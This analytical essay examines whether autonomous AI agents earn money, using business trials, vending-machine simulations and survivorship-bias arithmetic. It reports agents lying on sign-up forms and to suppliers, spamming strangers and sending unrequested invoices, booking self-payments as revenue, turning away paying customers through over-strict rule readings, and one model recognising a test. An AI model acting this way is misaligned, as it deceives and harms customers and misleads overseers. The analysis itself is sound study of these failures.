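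## Trials in which agents had to earn without human help

Luna and Claudius had staff, advisers and curious visitors, so their accounts can't show what either agent would have earned alone. Andon Labs took most of this help away in Make Me a Million-Bench. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 in capital for each. When the trial ended after 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

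### What the 15 businesses sold

Under the rules Faisal sets out, each business had a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent running it could start other agents to share the work. The agent had to deliver within 24 hours and make refunds easy. It could not send unsolicited messages or sell anything that customers could get by asking a chatbot. This last rule might have excluded the guide that made $41,000 for Felix, since a chatbot can explain how to set up an agent.

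Andon Labs gives the results for each business. The losses leave out the cost of computing.

| Model | Business | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
| | Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
| | Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
| | Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
| | Tacky & Bright | 0 | $95 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume | 0 | $18 |
| | Shack Atlas | 0 | $30 |
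| | Nolan Drawing Office | 0 | $64 |
| | Jolly Take | 0 | $81 |
| | Gathered Portrait | 0 | $254 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | ClearLoad | 1 | $265 |
| | Pine & Crew | 0 | $130 |
| | Hearthwish | 0 | $273 |
| | Giltpost | 0 | $303 |
| | DayRun Print | 0 | $311 |

Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away people who were ready to pay. Andon Labs, quoted by Faisal, concluded that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models. When every business loses money, ranking by profit favors the agent that does the least, so sales are a better measure of commercial ability here.

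Claude was far ahead on sales, making 11 of the 12 and taking in $697.91. Nearly all of that came from two businesses. Rescheck Desk sold $316 worth of energy-code reports to builders who needed permits, and the funeral business sold $338 worth of printed programmes. Both spent more on each order than the customer paid. Rescheck Desk's spending, calculated as its revenue plus its loss, was about $450 for four reports, or $113 for each $79 report. The funeral business, which had the highest revenue and the largest loss of the 15 businesses, spent about $420 on each $169 order.

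All 12 buyers came through Google Ads. They are much better evidence than the patrons and fans in earlier cases, because people who click on an advertisement for funeral programmes are presumably planning a funeral. The agents found these customers by paying the normal price for advertising.

How close was Claude to making a profit? It turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, against about 4% for a typical business that people run. Eleven sales at 1.7% implies about 650 clicks. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced 26 sales and, at the same average price, about $1,640. Claude's five businesses spent about $1,710 in total, so with an ordinary conversion rate they would have come within about $70 of breaking even, provided the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. (The 4% may be a harsh standard for a website that is three days old and has no reviews.)

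The average loss of $203 for Claude's businesses excludes the cost of computing, which Andon Labs did not publish. Agents in a similar 72-hour trial by Bottleneck Labs each used about $400 worth of computing. A bill of that size would have raised the average loss to about $600.

Neon lost the most, $256 per business, and made a single sale of $128. It was also the most independent of the three, completing tasks that the others tried to pass to a person. Part of that independence came from dishonesty. Neon twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to enter a false date of birth. An agent that lies needs less human help to get past an identity check, but its operator may lose the account later.

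Astra filed 21 requests for human help, although the rules allowed none. It is unclear whether anyone acted on them. If someone did, the trial was a little less autonomous than its rules required, but the help did not raise Astra's sales, which were zero.

Andon Labs ran the businesses on its own platform, Pion. The results are easier to trust because a profit would have been better advertising for Pion than 15 losses.

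### One agent with a working app

Starting a business from nothing in three days is hard, so an agent might do better with a product someone else has already built. Earlier in 2026, Bottleneck Labs, which runs experiments with autonomous agents, put its agent Saul in charge of GutCheck, a simple iPhone app that was already in Apple's App Store and had 61 users. Saul ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and had its own computer, unlimited computing, $250 in a bank account and a $100 virtual card. The lab told it to grow the business as much as possible in 24 hours.

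GutCheck ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue.

Saul started sensibly by checking the cash, users, subscriptions and code. It found several things to improve but decided that finding users mattered more. It spent most of the day trying to reach new users, without success. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta. So it sent many messages to people who had signed up to test the app.

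Saul did get help from one stranger, Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome. Saul asked him for permission to mention the app on the group's forum, and he agreed. When a check for bots stopped Saul from posting, Saul asked Roberts to post the message instead, and he agreed to that too. A polite human developer might well have got the same favour, so Saul deserves credit for getting it.

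Saul deserves less credit for its largest purchase, a $99.50 campaign on a user-testing service to get 50 people to try the app. It designed the campaign to give the testers a reason to buy a subscription, so any revenue from them would have been Saul's own money returned, minus fees. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting from a discounted $4.99 a year and ending at free.

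Saul's balance fell by $99.50, from $350 to $250.50, which is exactly what the testing campaign cost. The lab reported a loss of $447 in its headline, and the other $347.50 was presumably spent on computing.

Some of this failure was the lab's fault. Saul's bank could issue a virtual card but could not show its security code, which Bottleneck Labs admits it should have caught when it tested the setup. The login for the other card expired. Saul's browser then used up all the computer's memory, which froze Saul's work for three of the 24 hours, and Saul never noticed the cause. A person would have noticed and restarted the browser, so the memory problem, unlike the broken card, is evidence about the agent's ability.

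### Seven agents with $300 each

The second trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), added browsing tools that could get past bot checks. Seven models each got $300, a computer, a Stripe account, an email address and 72 hours. Their only instruction was to make as much money as they could, starting immediately.

The agents earned no money. Grok 4.5 recorded $5 of revenue, but it had paid that money to itself. Together the agents spent about $360 of their $2,100 in capital and used about $2,800 worth of computing, so computing made up nearly nine-tenths of the total cost. Most of them chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for over 40 hours without a break.

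The small number of visitors explains the lack of sales better than anything about the products. The seven businesses had a total of 11 genuine visitors. Even if 4% of visitors to such sites usually buy, there would be a 64% chance that none of the 11 would buy anything (0.96¹¹ ≈ 0.64). Too few people saw the products for the trial to show whether they were bad.

The agents sent 2,797 emails instead of buying advertisements. Grok, which offered to rewrite CVs, collected hundreds of job seekers' addresses from Hacker News and wrote to them so often that one recipient started a public thread to ask who else was getting the messages. Qwen 3.8, which the lab called Quinn, sold audits of public software projects. When its email provider cut it off, it paid for a subscription to another, which also blocked it. It then turned to Stripe, which emails a customer whenever a seller issues an invoice,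 and sent strangers 50 invoices for $49 to $599 each, for work they had not ordered. Grok did the same, with invoices totaling $81.

After complaints about the spam reached the lab, staff stopped Quinn's run and voided its invoices, which came to $12,350. They also stopped Grok and later disabled the email accounts. These interventions lowered the agents' possible revenue. If one recipient had paid a $599 invoice by mistake, Quinn would have shown more revenue than all the other agents combined, and the result would have looked like a success in a report that gave only the total. The operator would have had to return the money because the bill was false.

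Quinn also had one honest success, a small amount of publicity that it obtained by itself. It persuaded a programmer to recommend its service on X in exchange for a free audit, which the programmer said was useful.

### What the trials removed and what they supplied

| | Make Me a Million-Bench | Saul and GutCheck | Seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $1,000 per business | $350 | $300 each |
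| Time | 77 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Product | The agent had to invent one | A working app with 61 users | The agent had to invent one |
| Accounts | Bank, card, Stripe, hosting, email | Bank, card, email, App Store listing | Bank, Stripe, email |
| Writing to strangers | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Revenue | $826 | $0 | $0 |

These agents had no patron and no operator who promoted the business to an existing audience. Nobody chose their product (except in Saul's case) or told them what to do next. The trials therefore come close to measuring autonomous earnings as defined here, and are better evidence about them than any of the founders' stories.

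The labs gave the agents a lot for free. They supplied capital, computing, a legal identity, and accounts that an agent can't open in its own name. Engineers also spent an unstated number of hours connecting the tools. An agent that had to cover all this from its own revenue would have lost much more than the tables show.

The labs also took on the legal risk. Quinn did not have to answer the people it had billed, because Bottleneck Labs did.

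### How much 15 failures can prove

If none of 15 businesses made a profit, how often might such businesses make one? Assume that every business has the same probability p of ending in profit, and that the result of one doesn't affect another. The probability of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With a success rate any higher than this, a run of n failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

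| Failures in a row | Trial | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | All of Make Me a Million-Bench | 18% |
| 7 | The seven models | 35% |
| 5 | One model in Make Me a Million-Bench | 45% |
| 1 | Saul | 95% |

The largest trial is therefore consistent with any success rate from zero to about one in six. For any single model, the rate could be as high as almost one in two. Saul's failure alone is consistent with almost any success rate.

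These bounds overstate the evidence because five runs of one model share the same weights and habits, so they are not five independent attempts. If Astra tends to decide against spending money, it will tend to do so in all five runs. The sales fit this pattern, since four of Claude's businesses sold something, compared with one of Neon's and none of Astra's. All 15 businesses also launched on the same day, into the same pre-Christmas market and under the same rules.

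Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each model has m runs and the correlation between the results of two runs of the same model is ρ, then n runs give about as much information as n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. Here n is 15 and m is 5. Nobody knows ρ, but if it were 0.5, the 15 businesses would count as about five independent attempts, and the upper bound would rise from 18% to 45%. If all runs of a model always ended the same way, the 15 businesses would count as only three attempts, and the bound would be 63%.

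Bottleneck Labs' trial used seven different models, so its result doesn't depend on a single model. But all seven had the same tools and the same one-line instruction, and a fault in either could have made them all fail.

Another reason for caution is that a low success rate is compatible with good average earnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that one business in 20 makes $10,000, and that the other 19 each lose $183, the average loss across the 15 in the trial. An operator who started many such businesses would make about $326 per business on average, but a given set of 15 would all fail 46% of the time. Venture capital funds also rely on a few large successes to cover many losses. The trial therefore can't rule out that a large fleet of agents would make money, although nothing in its results suggests that any of the 15 businesses was about to succeed.

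### Are three days too short?

Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either. Advertisers usually need time to find out which wording sells, and new shops need time to collect reviews. Project Vend lost money in its first month but had largely stopped doing so by the end of the year, after many changes.

The objection has some merit for Claude's better businesses. Rescheck Desk would have broken even, excluding computing costs, if it had cut its spending per order by about 30%. A competent advertiser might manage that in a few weeks by dropping ads that brought clicks but no buyers. The funeral business needed a cut of about 60%, which is much harder. Some of the spending may also have gone to one-time purchases.

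But more time also means more losses if the business doesn't improve. At the pace of the trial, Claude's five businesses would have used up their $5,000 in about 16 days. Andon Market was still losing money after five months, even with staff and national press coverage.

I think the objection is right about what agents might build in a year, but it doesn't support the most popular claims about what they have already done, because those claims also cover short periods. Felix is said to have created a product and put it on sale in one night, and the headline about Ron covers 13 days. If an agent could bring in thousands of dollars that quickly by itself, there should have been some sign of it in a three-day trial. The 15 businesses in the trial made $826 in total sales. Unlike the agents in these trials, Ron and Felix had founders with audiences.

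Andon Labs' ban on contacting strangers may also have closed off the cheapest way to make a sale, since many small firms find their first clients by writing to them. Bottleneck Labs allowed such contact, and its agents sent 2,797 emails without selling anything. If each email had been a separate chance of a sale, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be roughly one sale per 900 emails. The evidence is weaker than that because the agents wrote to many of the same people several times. These were also older models, and a newer one might write to fewer people with a better offer. Still, the ban probably reduced sales by Andon Labs' agents very little, and it prevented a lot of unsolicited email.

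The best argument for strict rules is that they are the same for every agent. All three models had the same capital, accounts, market and time, so the gap between Claude's 11 sales and Astra's none is probably due to the models. Comparing founders' stories could not show this, because Houston and Eliason differ in their skills, audiences and products as well as in their agents. But neither lab tested a person under the same conditions, with $1,000, 77 hours and no permission to write to strangers, so we can't say whether 15 losses is a bad result or a normal one.

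### A simulated year with a vending machine

Simulations avoid the problem of short trials because they can cover a year in much less time. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and manages an imaginary vending machine in San Francisco for one year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

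Agents do much better on this simulated benchmark than in the real trials. By mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 was 12th, with $9,628. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the computing cost of a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which finished with $14,428. After subtracting computing costs and the initial $500, Astra still made about $14,200 and Sol about $13,800.

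Scores have also risen quickly. The best Grok model went from $35 to $10,537 in a few releases. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times what the leading model makes.

These agents can make $14,000 in a simulated year, while real businesses run by similar models lose money in three days, because the simulation supplies the customers. Andon Labs programmed sales to depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week. People walk past the simulated machine whether or not anyone has heard of it, so an agent that stocks popular drinks at reasonable prices will sell them. Claude's real businesses had to pay for every visitor, and the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial got hardly any. Vending-Bench 2 measures purchasing, pricing and staying organised over thousands of messages, which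 are real parts of running a shop, but it doesn't test attracting customers, which Houston's TikTok account did for Ron.

The models also ranked differently in the simulation and the real trial. Fable 5.2 was 12th in the simulation but was the only model that sold steadily in the real trial. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing in the real trial, although its predecessor ranked near the top in the simulation. One reason for the difference may be that Fable recognised the simulation. 新智元 reports that Fable recalled the paper about the benchmark, including how the program calculates demand, and suspected that a bankrupt supplier and a complaining customer were part of the test. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than other models for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of Fable's low score.

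Some simulated profits also come from conduct that might not work on real suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged about 21% less than the prices it was actually paying. In another, it claimed to be paying a discounted price that its supplier had in fact refused, and the new supplier matched it. Andon Labs also caught GPT-6 Sol lying to suppliers and keeping goods that nobody had charged it for. A real wholesaler might ask to see an old invoice, or stop answering after a second missed payment. Dishonesty is not necessary for a good score, though, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and made more than either model.

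### Tests that supply the market or the client

KellyBench, from the AI company General Reasoning, replaces customers with a betting market. An agent gets a sum of money and past football data, then bets its way through a season of English Premier League matches. The name refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to stake. If a winning bet pays b dollars for each dollar staked and the bettor wins with probability p, the rule is to stake a fraction

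f = p − (1 − p) ÷ b

of the money available. At even odds (b = 1) with a 55% chance of winning, the stake is 0.55 − 0.45 = 10%. If the chance is only 50%, the formula gives zero and the right decision is not to bet.

In this betting test, people's generosity has almost no effect on what an agent earns. A bet pays the same whether a famous investor or an unknown program placed it, and an entertaining personality doesn't change the score of a match. The agent has to estimate the probability of each result better than the market does, and by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin. When General Reasoning published its results in spring 2026, every model it tested had lost money on average, though those models are now several releases old. Most businesses have to find someone to trade with, but the test would have supplied even a profitable agent with a market, because it offers a price on every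 match and someone always takes the bet.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. The models in the trials above are all newer, so current agents would probably do considerably better.

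Because the projects had real prices, an agent's accepted work can be valued at what a freelancer would have charged. That value includes no money from patrons, and publicity can't raise it. But an agent in this test never has to win the job, because a client has already decided what to buy, written the brief, gathered the files and agreed to a price. Ron had no such client when it offered market research on Fiverr.

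## How the visible cases are selected

Andon Labs reported the results of all 15 businesses in its trial, so readers can see that none made a profit. Founders' stories can't be compared with a full count of attempts, because nobody knows how many other people gave an agent $100 and switched it off a month later. Survivorship bias is the error of judging all attempts by those that succeeded and stayed visible. At least four filters cause it in stories about agents that earn money.

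### From a run to a headline

Operators announce successes more often than failures, because an agent that earns $5,000 gives them more to post about than one that produces only a computing bill and some unfinished websites. Many of the failures that do become public are disclosed as part of the story of a later success. For example, Houston's failed TikTok shop and Fiverr listing are known because Heyron then made money and he told the whole story in an interview.

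Platforms then spread surprising stories further than dull ones. Most people expect a chatbot left alone with $100 to earn nothing, so they have little reason to share a story in which that happens. Each retelling also tends to leave out whatever makes the story less surprising, such as the help people gave.

Some operators gain by crediting the AI because they sell courses, tokens or agents to people who want the same result. In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, an AI operator named Tally has $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. On day 2 its product was a $39 playbook explaining how Tally works. It would have to sell 257 copies to reach the target, and customers are more likely to want the playbook if Tally seems to do everything by itself. This filter therefore affects what a story says as well as whether anyone tells it. It also makes the evidence circular,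 since each copy sold counts as money the agent earned and so helps to advertise the next copy. (The incentive doesn't guarantee sales. Tally had sold nothing, and it had found another AI with similar kits that was still at $0 after about 200 days.)

Finally, people tend to quote figures from the peak. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* counts payments to online services that agents use. On 27 November 2026, the count for the previous seven days was 54% higher than for the week before, but on 5 December the same comparison showed a 26% fall. An article reporting either change could have been accurate, but the increase would have been much more newsworthy.

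Tokens give more extreme examples. MEXC's *Agents AI Price Today*, a crypto exchange's price page, covers the token of a platform for launching AI agents. At the token's highest price, the present supply would have been worth about $15.5 million. The page lists that supply at $54,235, less than 0.4% of the peak figure. This is one token, chosen to illustrate the problem, but anyone who read about it only at its peak would still think of it as a $15 million success.

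### A worked example with 10,000 runs

Suppose that 10,000 operators each run an agent. A hundred of the agents earn $5,000 and the rest earn nothing. Half of the successes become public, but only one in 200 of the failures does. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | All runs | Public runs |
|---|---|---|
| Earned $5,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Earned nothing | 9,900 | About 50 |
| Success rate | 1% | About 50% |
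| Average earnings | $50 | About $2,500 |

Every public report in this example is accurate, and about half describe failures. A reader who averaged all the reports would still overestimate earnings fiftyfold.

Costs make the error worse. If each run cost $100, the average operator would lose $50, but the public runs would average a profit of about $2,400. Someone relying on the public runs to decide whether to start an agent would mistake a bad investment for an excellent one.

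The size of the distortion depends on how much more likely a success is than a failure to become public. If that ratio is k and the true success rate is p, then

public odds of success = k × p ÷ (1 − p).

In the example, k = 0.5 ÷ 0.005 = 100. The true odds are 1 to 99, so the public odds are 100 to 99, a probability of just over 50%.

The filters' effects multiply, so k can reach 100 even if no single filter is that strong. If operators are ten times as likely to announce a success as a failure, and platforms are ten times as likely to spread an announced success as an announced failure, k is already 100. The snapshot filter doesn't change k, but it inflates the $5,000, because a success appears to earn more than it usually does when its operator reports its best month.

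We can't estimate the true success rate from public reports without knowing k, which is how many times as likely a success is to be reported as a failure. If half of all public reports describe successes, the true success rate is 9% when k is 10, 1% when k is 100 and 0.1% when k is 1,000. None of the evidence on agents' earnings measures k, and k would stop mattering only if operators registered their runs in advance.

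Some successes stay hidden too. An operator whose agent has found a profitable niche has a good reason not to tell competitors. If only one in 20 successes became public, k would fall to 10, and the public record would show five successes among about 55 reports. The public success rate of 9% would still be nine times too high, and readers would not know about the other 95 agents that had made money.

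### Six agents with $600 each

A story that circulated in 2026 shows how a retelling can generalize from a single source. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* says that a Japanese research team gave six AI agents $600 each and left them unattended. Five ran out of money, while the sixth, Sami, supported itself by looking for paid work and selling books. Enterprise DNA, which offers AI agents and apps to businesses, warned that its information came from a single thread on X, but still suggested that agents may not need a company's budget or a person's credit card.

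The original source is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on artificial life that follows the six agents for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026.

| The popular version | The researchers' account |
|---|---|
| The team gave no supervision. | The team created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for. |
| One agent earned enough to survive. | No agent earned enough to keep going before its $600 ran out. |
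| Sami funded itself. | From 9 May the team kept the agents alive with an allowance of $15 a day. |
| Sami wrote books to sell. | Sami sold one book, for $5, in mid-June. |

That sale would have paid for eight hours of the allowance. The paper's coverage ends in mid-June, so five of the agents may well have shut down later. But if Sami was still running after five months, it was most likely because somebody was still paying for it.

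Sami's own posts are much less flattering than the popular version. In *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget*, sami openlife (2026) reported that after four days it had no income and faced 16 to 29 competing bids for every job on NEAR Agent Market, where it was bidding about $30 a job. If every bidder has an equal chance of winning, a $30 bid is worth $1 to $1.76 on average, so Sami would have needed 9 to 15 bids a day to earn $15 a day. It had made four bids in four days, and the market later rejected every bid Sami made.

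Total earnings were $50 by day 79, all from one client who wanted a bot, according to samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes the $5 book sale as the first income any of the agents earned outside tasks the researchers assigned. The $50 job may have come through the researchers.

The spending figure is also doubtful. It equals exactly 79 days at $30, so it looks like a daily budget multiplied out rather than a bill. Sami gave the same total in a post dated day 75, *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*. But Sami does state the main point clearly in that post, writing, "I do not pay for my own existence."

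### Operators who publish failures

A few other operators have published accounts of runs that earned little or nothing. *781 Cycles. $0 Revenue* (2026) is a post-mortem of a company of 14 agents, each imitating a well-known expert, with a "Bezos Model" as chief executive. The agents built more than 13 products and attracted no users. The post-mortem attributes this to identity checks, because search engines, social networks and app stores all required a verified person.

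Zero Human Corp's *$4,999 spent. $207 earned. 7 products. The Day 30 Report is live* describes 11 agents and a human board member who set their direction. The agents built seven products in eight days, but the board member had to unlock every payment and social media account they needed.

In BrandonWio's *30 days building with ClawdBot* (2026), the agent worked on more than 12 projects, and only one made a sale. Some of the work was useless because the owner already had what the agent built, including a working payment system.

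*My AI Agent Finally Made Money* (agenthustler, 2026) describes an agent that earned nothing for months. It then started publishing web scrapers (programs that collect data from websites) on Apify, a marketplace where people were already looking for them. One of its 42 scrapers earned some money, but less than the $20 needed for a payout. Selection can also happen within a single run like this one, because a report on only that scraper would describe a success and leave out the other 41.

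| Run | Length | Revenue | Stated costs | What it offers readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *781 Cycles. $0 Revenue* | 781 cycles | $0 | Not given | The agents' code, free |
| Zero Human Corp | 30 days | $207 | $4,999 for computing | A $29 guide and a $199 starter kit |
| BrandonWio | 30 days | $47 | $411 a month | A newsletter |
| agenthustler | 41 days | $6.74 | Not given | The scrapers |
| samiopenlife | 79 days | $50 | About $2,370 | Essays for $5 |

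These five runs earned an average of about $62, which happens to be close to the $50 in the worked example. But they aren't a random sample of agents either. All the figures are self-reported, and operators choose whether to publish their failures.

Honest accounts of failure also attract readers. People liked the honesty of agenthustler's earlier post about earning $0, and many developers wanted to know what happened next. Zero Human Corp's starter kit consists of files from a business that had lost almost $4,800, so its frankness about the loss is part of the sales pitch. Someone whose agent ran for a weekend and sold nothing has less to write about than someone whose 14 agents failed 781 times, so published failures are probably more ambitious than typical ones.

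A snapshot can also make an agent look worse than it is. BrandonWio's business landed a $3,000 client on the day of the post about $47. A post written a month later might have reported $3,047, though it is unclear whether the agent or its owner won that client.

The most useful part of these reports may be their explanation of why the agents failed. Most of the agents could build products quickly but could not find buyers. The same thing happened in the Bottleneck Labs trial, where seven businesses had 11 genuine visitors in total. The two sources together are stronger evidence than either alone, because the lab published the results of all seven models.

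### Records that include the failures

A better source would count every attempt, including failures. AgentMarketIndex comes closer to this than any collection of stories. It lists services that agents can call over the internet, mostly through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and x402, a standard that lets software pay for a web request. On 5 December 2026 it listed 214,572 services, of which 97,660 showed measured use. Calls to those 97,660 services over 30 days were worth $87,487 at list price, or about 90 cents each.

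AgentMarketIndex calculates this figure by multiplying the number of calls by the provider's published price, not from settled revenue, so a free trial or the provider's own test would count at full price. Its *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* lists verified earnings as unknown because the site has no payment receipts for individual services.

Agents are the intended customers of these services, but the sellers may be ordinary software companies, so the 90 cents is not what an average agent earns. The other 116,912 services may have had some use that nobody measured.

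If the $87,487 total is about right, at most 17 of the 97,660 services could have taken in $5,000 or more that month. Most probably made much less than the 90-cent average, because use tends to be concentrated in a few services. Among the MCP services with install counts, ten account for 65% of all installs. If ten services took the same share of the money, the rest would average about 31 cents. Heyron, which reached the news, took in $15,282 in its latest 30 days even after its decline, probably thousands of times what a typical service in the catalogue made.

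The publicity for RentAHuman, the site where agents hire people, can also be compared with its public job postings. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 postings visible on 20 February 2026. The site gives each poster an identifier that depends on how they connected. Based on these identifiers, 204 postings came through the website, 52 through keys for automated access and 47 through MCP. The two software channels together produced 99 postings (32.7%), from only 28 identifiers.

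The share of postings made through software channels could overstate the share made by agents, since anyone with a key can write a short script to post their own work. It could also understate it, because a bot that controls a browser looks like a person using the website. The site's own label for posters doesn't help distinguish agents from people, since it read "human" on 300 of the 303 postings, including all 47 that came through MCP.

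A later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), examined 779 tasks visible on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Labels identified the poster as an agent or bot on 72 of them (9%), which came from 20 displayed names. The earlier study counted channels rather than labels, so the difference between 33% and 9% doesn't show that automated hiring fell. In both studies, most postings on a site known for its AI employers seem to have come from people.

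A platform's headline number can also mislead. In February the homepage advertised 12,049 "total bounties", its word for jobs. The 303 postings offered exactly 12,049 places for workers, so the site was apparently counting a job for 500 people as 500 jobs. By the end of May, 404 of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks were marked "cancelled".

The marketplaces we see are selected in the same way as the agents. YeckehZaare also searched two similar sites, Human Pages and GoHireHumans, and found one listing on the first and none on the second. A study of how agents hire people that looked only at RentAHuman would therefore cover only the one site that attracted much business. All of these records concern agents that spend money, so we can't use them to determine how often agents earn it.

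### What selection cannot explain

Selection inflates apparent success rates and averages, but it doesn't make a documented success false. Heyron's verified revenue would be just as real if 10,000 similar businesses had failed. One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a business built with an agent can't find paying customers.

Selection makes it harder to tell why the visible agents succeeded, and luck is one possible reason. If the 100 successes in the worked example were pure luck, the same agents would succeed only about 1% of the time on their next attempt. They would succeed far more often if they were better than the others. A founder's second and third businesses with the same agent are therefore better evidence than the first, as long as we hear about them whether they succeed or fail.

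The filters may also make an operator's audience look more important than it is. Suppose ten of 100 successful operators have a large following, but it did nothing for their sales. If all ten become publicly known but only one in ten of the others does, the public record will contain ten operators with a following and nine without. Followings will then seem to have contributed to about half of all successes, though only a tenth of the successful operators have one.

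So the fact that both Houston and Eliason had an audience is weak evidence that an agent needs one. Houston's failure on Fiverr, where he didn't have his viewers, is better evidence.

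## Experiments that could separate the agent's part from the human part

Houston's agent failed on Fiverr and succeeded with his TikTok viewers, but both the product and the audience changed between the two attempts. An experiment would change only the audience. The table lists such a comparison for each human contribution, followed by two controls that test the agent's own ability.

| To measure | Compare | What the difference estimates |
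|---|---|---|
| Patrons | All income with income from strangers at market prices | How much money came from goodwill |
| Amplification | Businesses the operator announces with businesses it keeps quiet about | What the operator's audience is worth |
| Novelty | Customers who read that an AI runs the shop with customers who don't | What the AI story adds or costs |
| Setup | The full package with the package minus one item | What that item is worth to this agent |
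| Interventions | A run that gets help with a copy that doesn't | What the help was worth at that moment |
| Skill against people | The agent with a person who has the same package | Whether the agent does better than a human founder |
| Skill at all | The agent with a weaker model or a simple script | How much of the money required a capable agent |

### Gifts and friendly purchases

Careful bookkeeping can exclude most of the money from patrons. Before launch, the operator lists everyone connected with the project, such as staff, investors and their families, and later excludes whatever they pay. Payments from everyone else count only up to the market price of what they bought. The operator also excludes the agent's payments to itself, such as the $5 that Grok 4.5 recorded as revenue in the Bottleneck Labs trial.

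The operator should keep gifts in a separate account that the agent can't touch until the trial ends, because subtracting them afterwards misses any money the agent makes by investing them. Suppose a fan gives an agent $500, and the agent spends it on advertising that brings in $750 of sales to strangers. Subtracting the $500 gift would still leave $750 of revenue that the agent wouldn't have earned without the fan.

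### Announced and unannounced businesses

Suppose an agent starts 40 businesses with the same capital and launch date. The operator picks 20 at random, posts about them to its followers, and says nothing about the others. The difference in average profit between the two groups is what the operator's audience adds. The result applies only to that audience, so a report should give its size, because an operator with 500 followers can't expect the same gain as one with half a million.

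The main danger is that publicity will reach the unannounced shops. Followers who like one shop may look for the others, and a reporter may publish the whole list. Using separate names and web addresses helps, and the operator can wait until the end to reveal the list. The shops also shouldn't compete with one another. If a customer buys from an announced shop instead of an unannounced one, the first gains a sale and the second loses one, so the comparison exaggerates the announcement's effect.

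An operator with only a few businesses can instead randomise when it publicises each one. Andon Labs publicised all four of its radio stations on the same day, so the effect of the publicity can't be separated from the effect of anything else that changed around then. If it had announced one station a week in random order, it could have compared the stations already announced with those still waiting.

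### Customers who don't know about the AI

The post that draws attention to a business usually also reveals that an AI runs it, so the effects of amplification and novelty are easy to confuse. To separate them, the operator can announce some shops as AI experiments and others as new shops. Within a single shop, the operator can randomly show each visitor the same page with or without the AI story. The products, prices and refund terms stay the same.

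It is hard to guess which page would sell more. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers whom a company randomly assigned to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. The chatbots sold as much as proficient workers when customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, but telling customers beforehand cut purchases by about 80%. The effect was smaller among customers with previous experience of AI, so it has probably shrunk since 2019. At Andon Market, however, the AI is part of the attraction, so hiding it could lower the agent's earnings.

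The law limits when an experimenter can hide that an agent is an AI. In *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), sales agents introduced themselves as AI, in line with California's bot disclosure law and the EU AI Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The EU rules cover AI systems that interact with people, so they apply to an agent that answers customers' emails but may not apply to one that only chooses stock and sets prices behind an ordinary website.

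A lawful trial would therefore vary only how prominently the shop advertises its AI. The agent would still tell any customer who writes in that it is an AI. The analysis should keep customers who saw the plain page and then wrote in as part of the plain-page group. Dropping them would remove the most inquisitive customers from only one group, so the two groups would no longer be comparable.

Some buyers may object when they later learn that an AI sold them something. The operator can tell every buyer when the trial ends and offer a refund. The share who accept would show how many minded. Concealment is harder to justify for donations than for sales, because a donor gets no product and may care a lot about who is asking.

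### Removing one item from the setup

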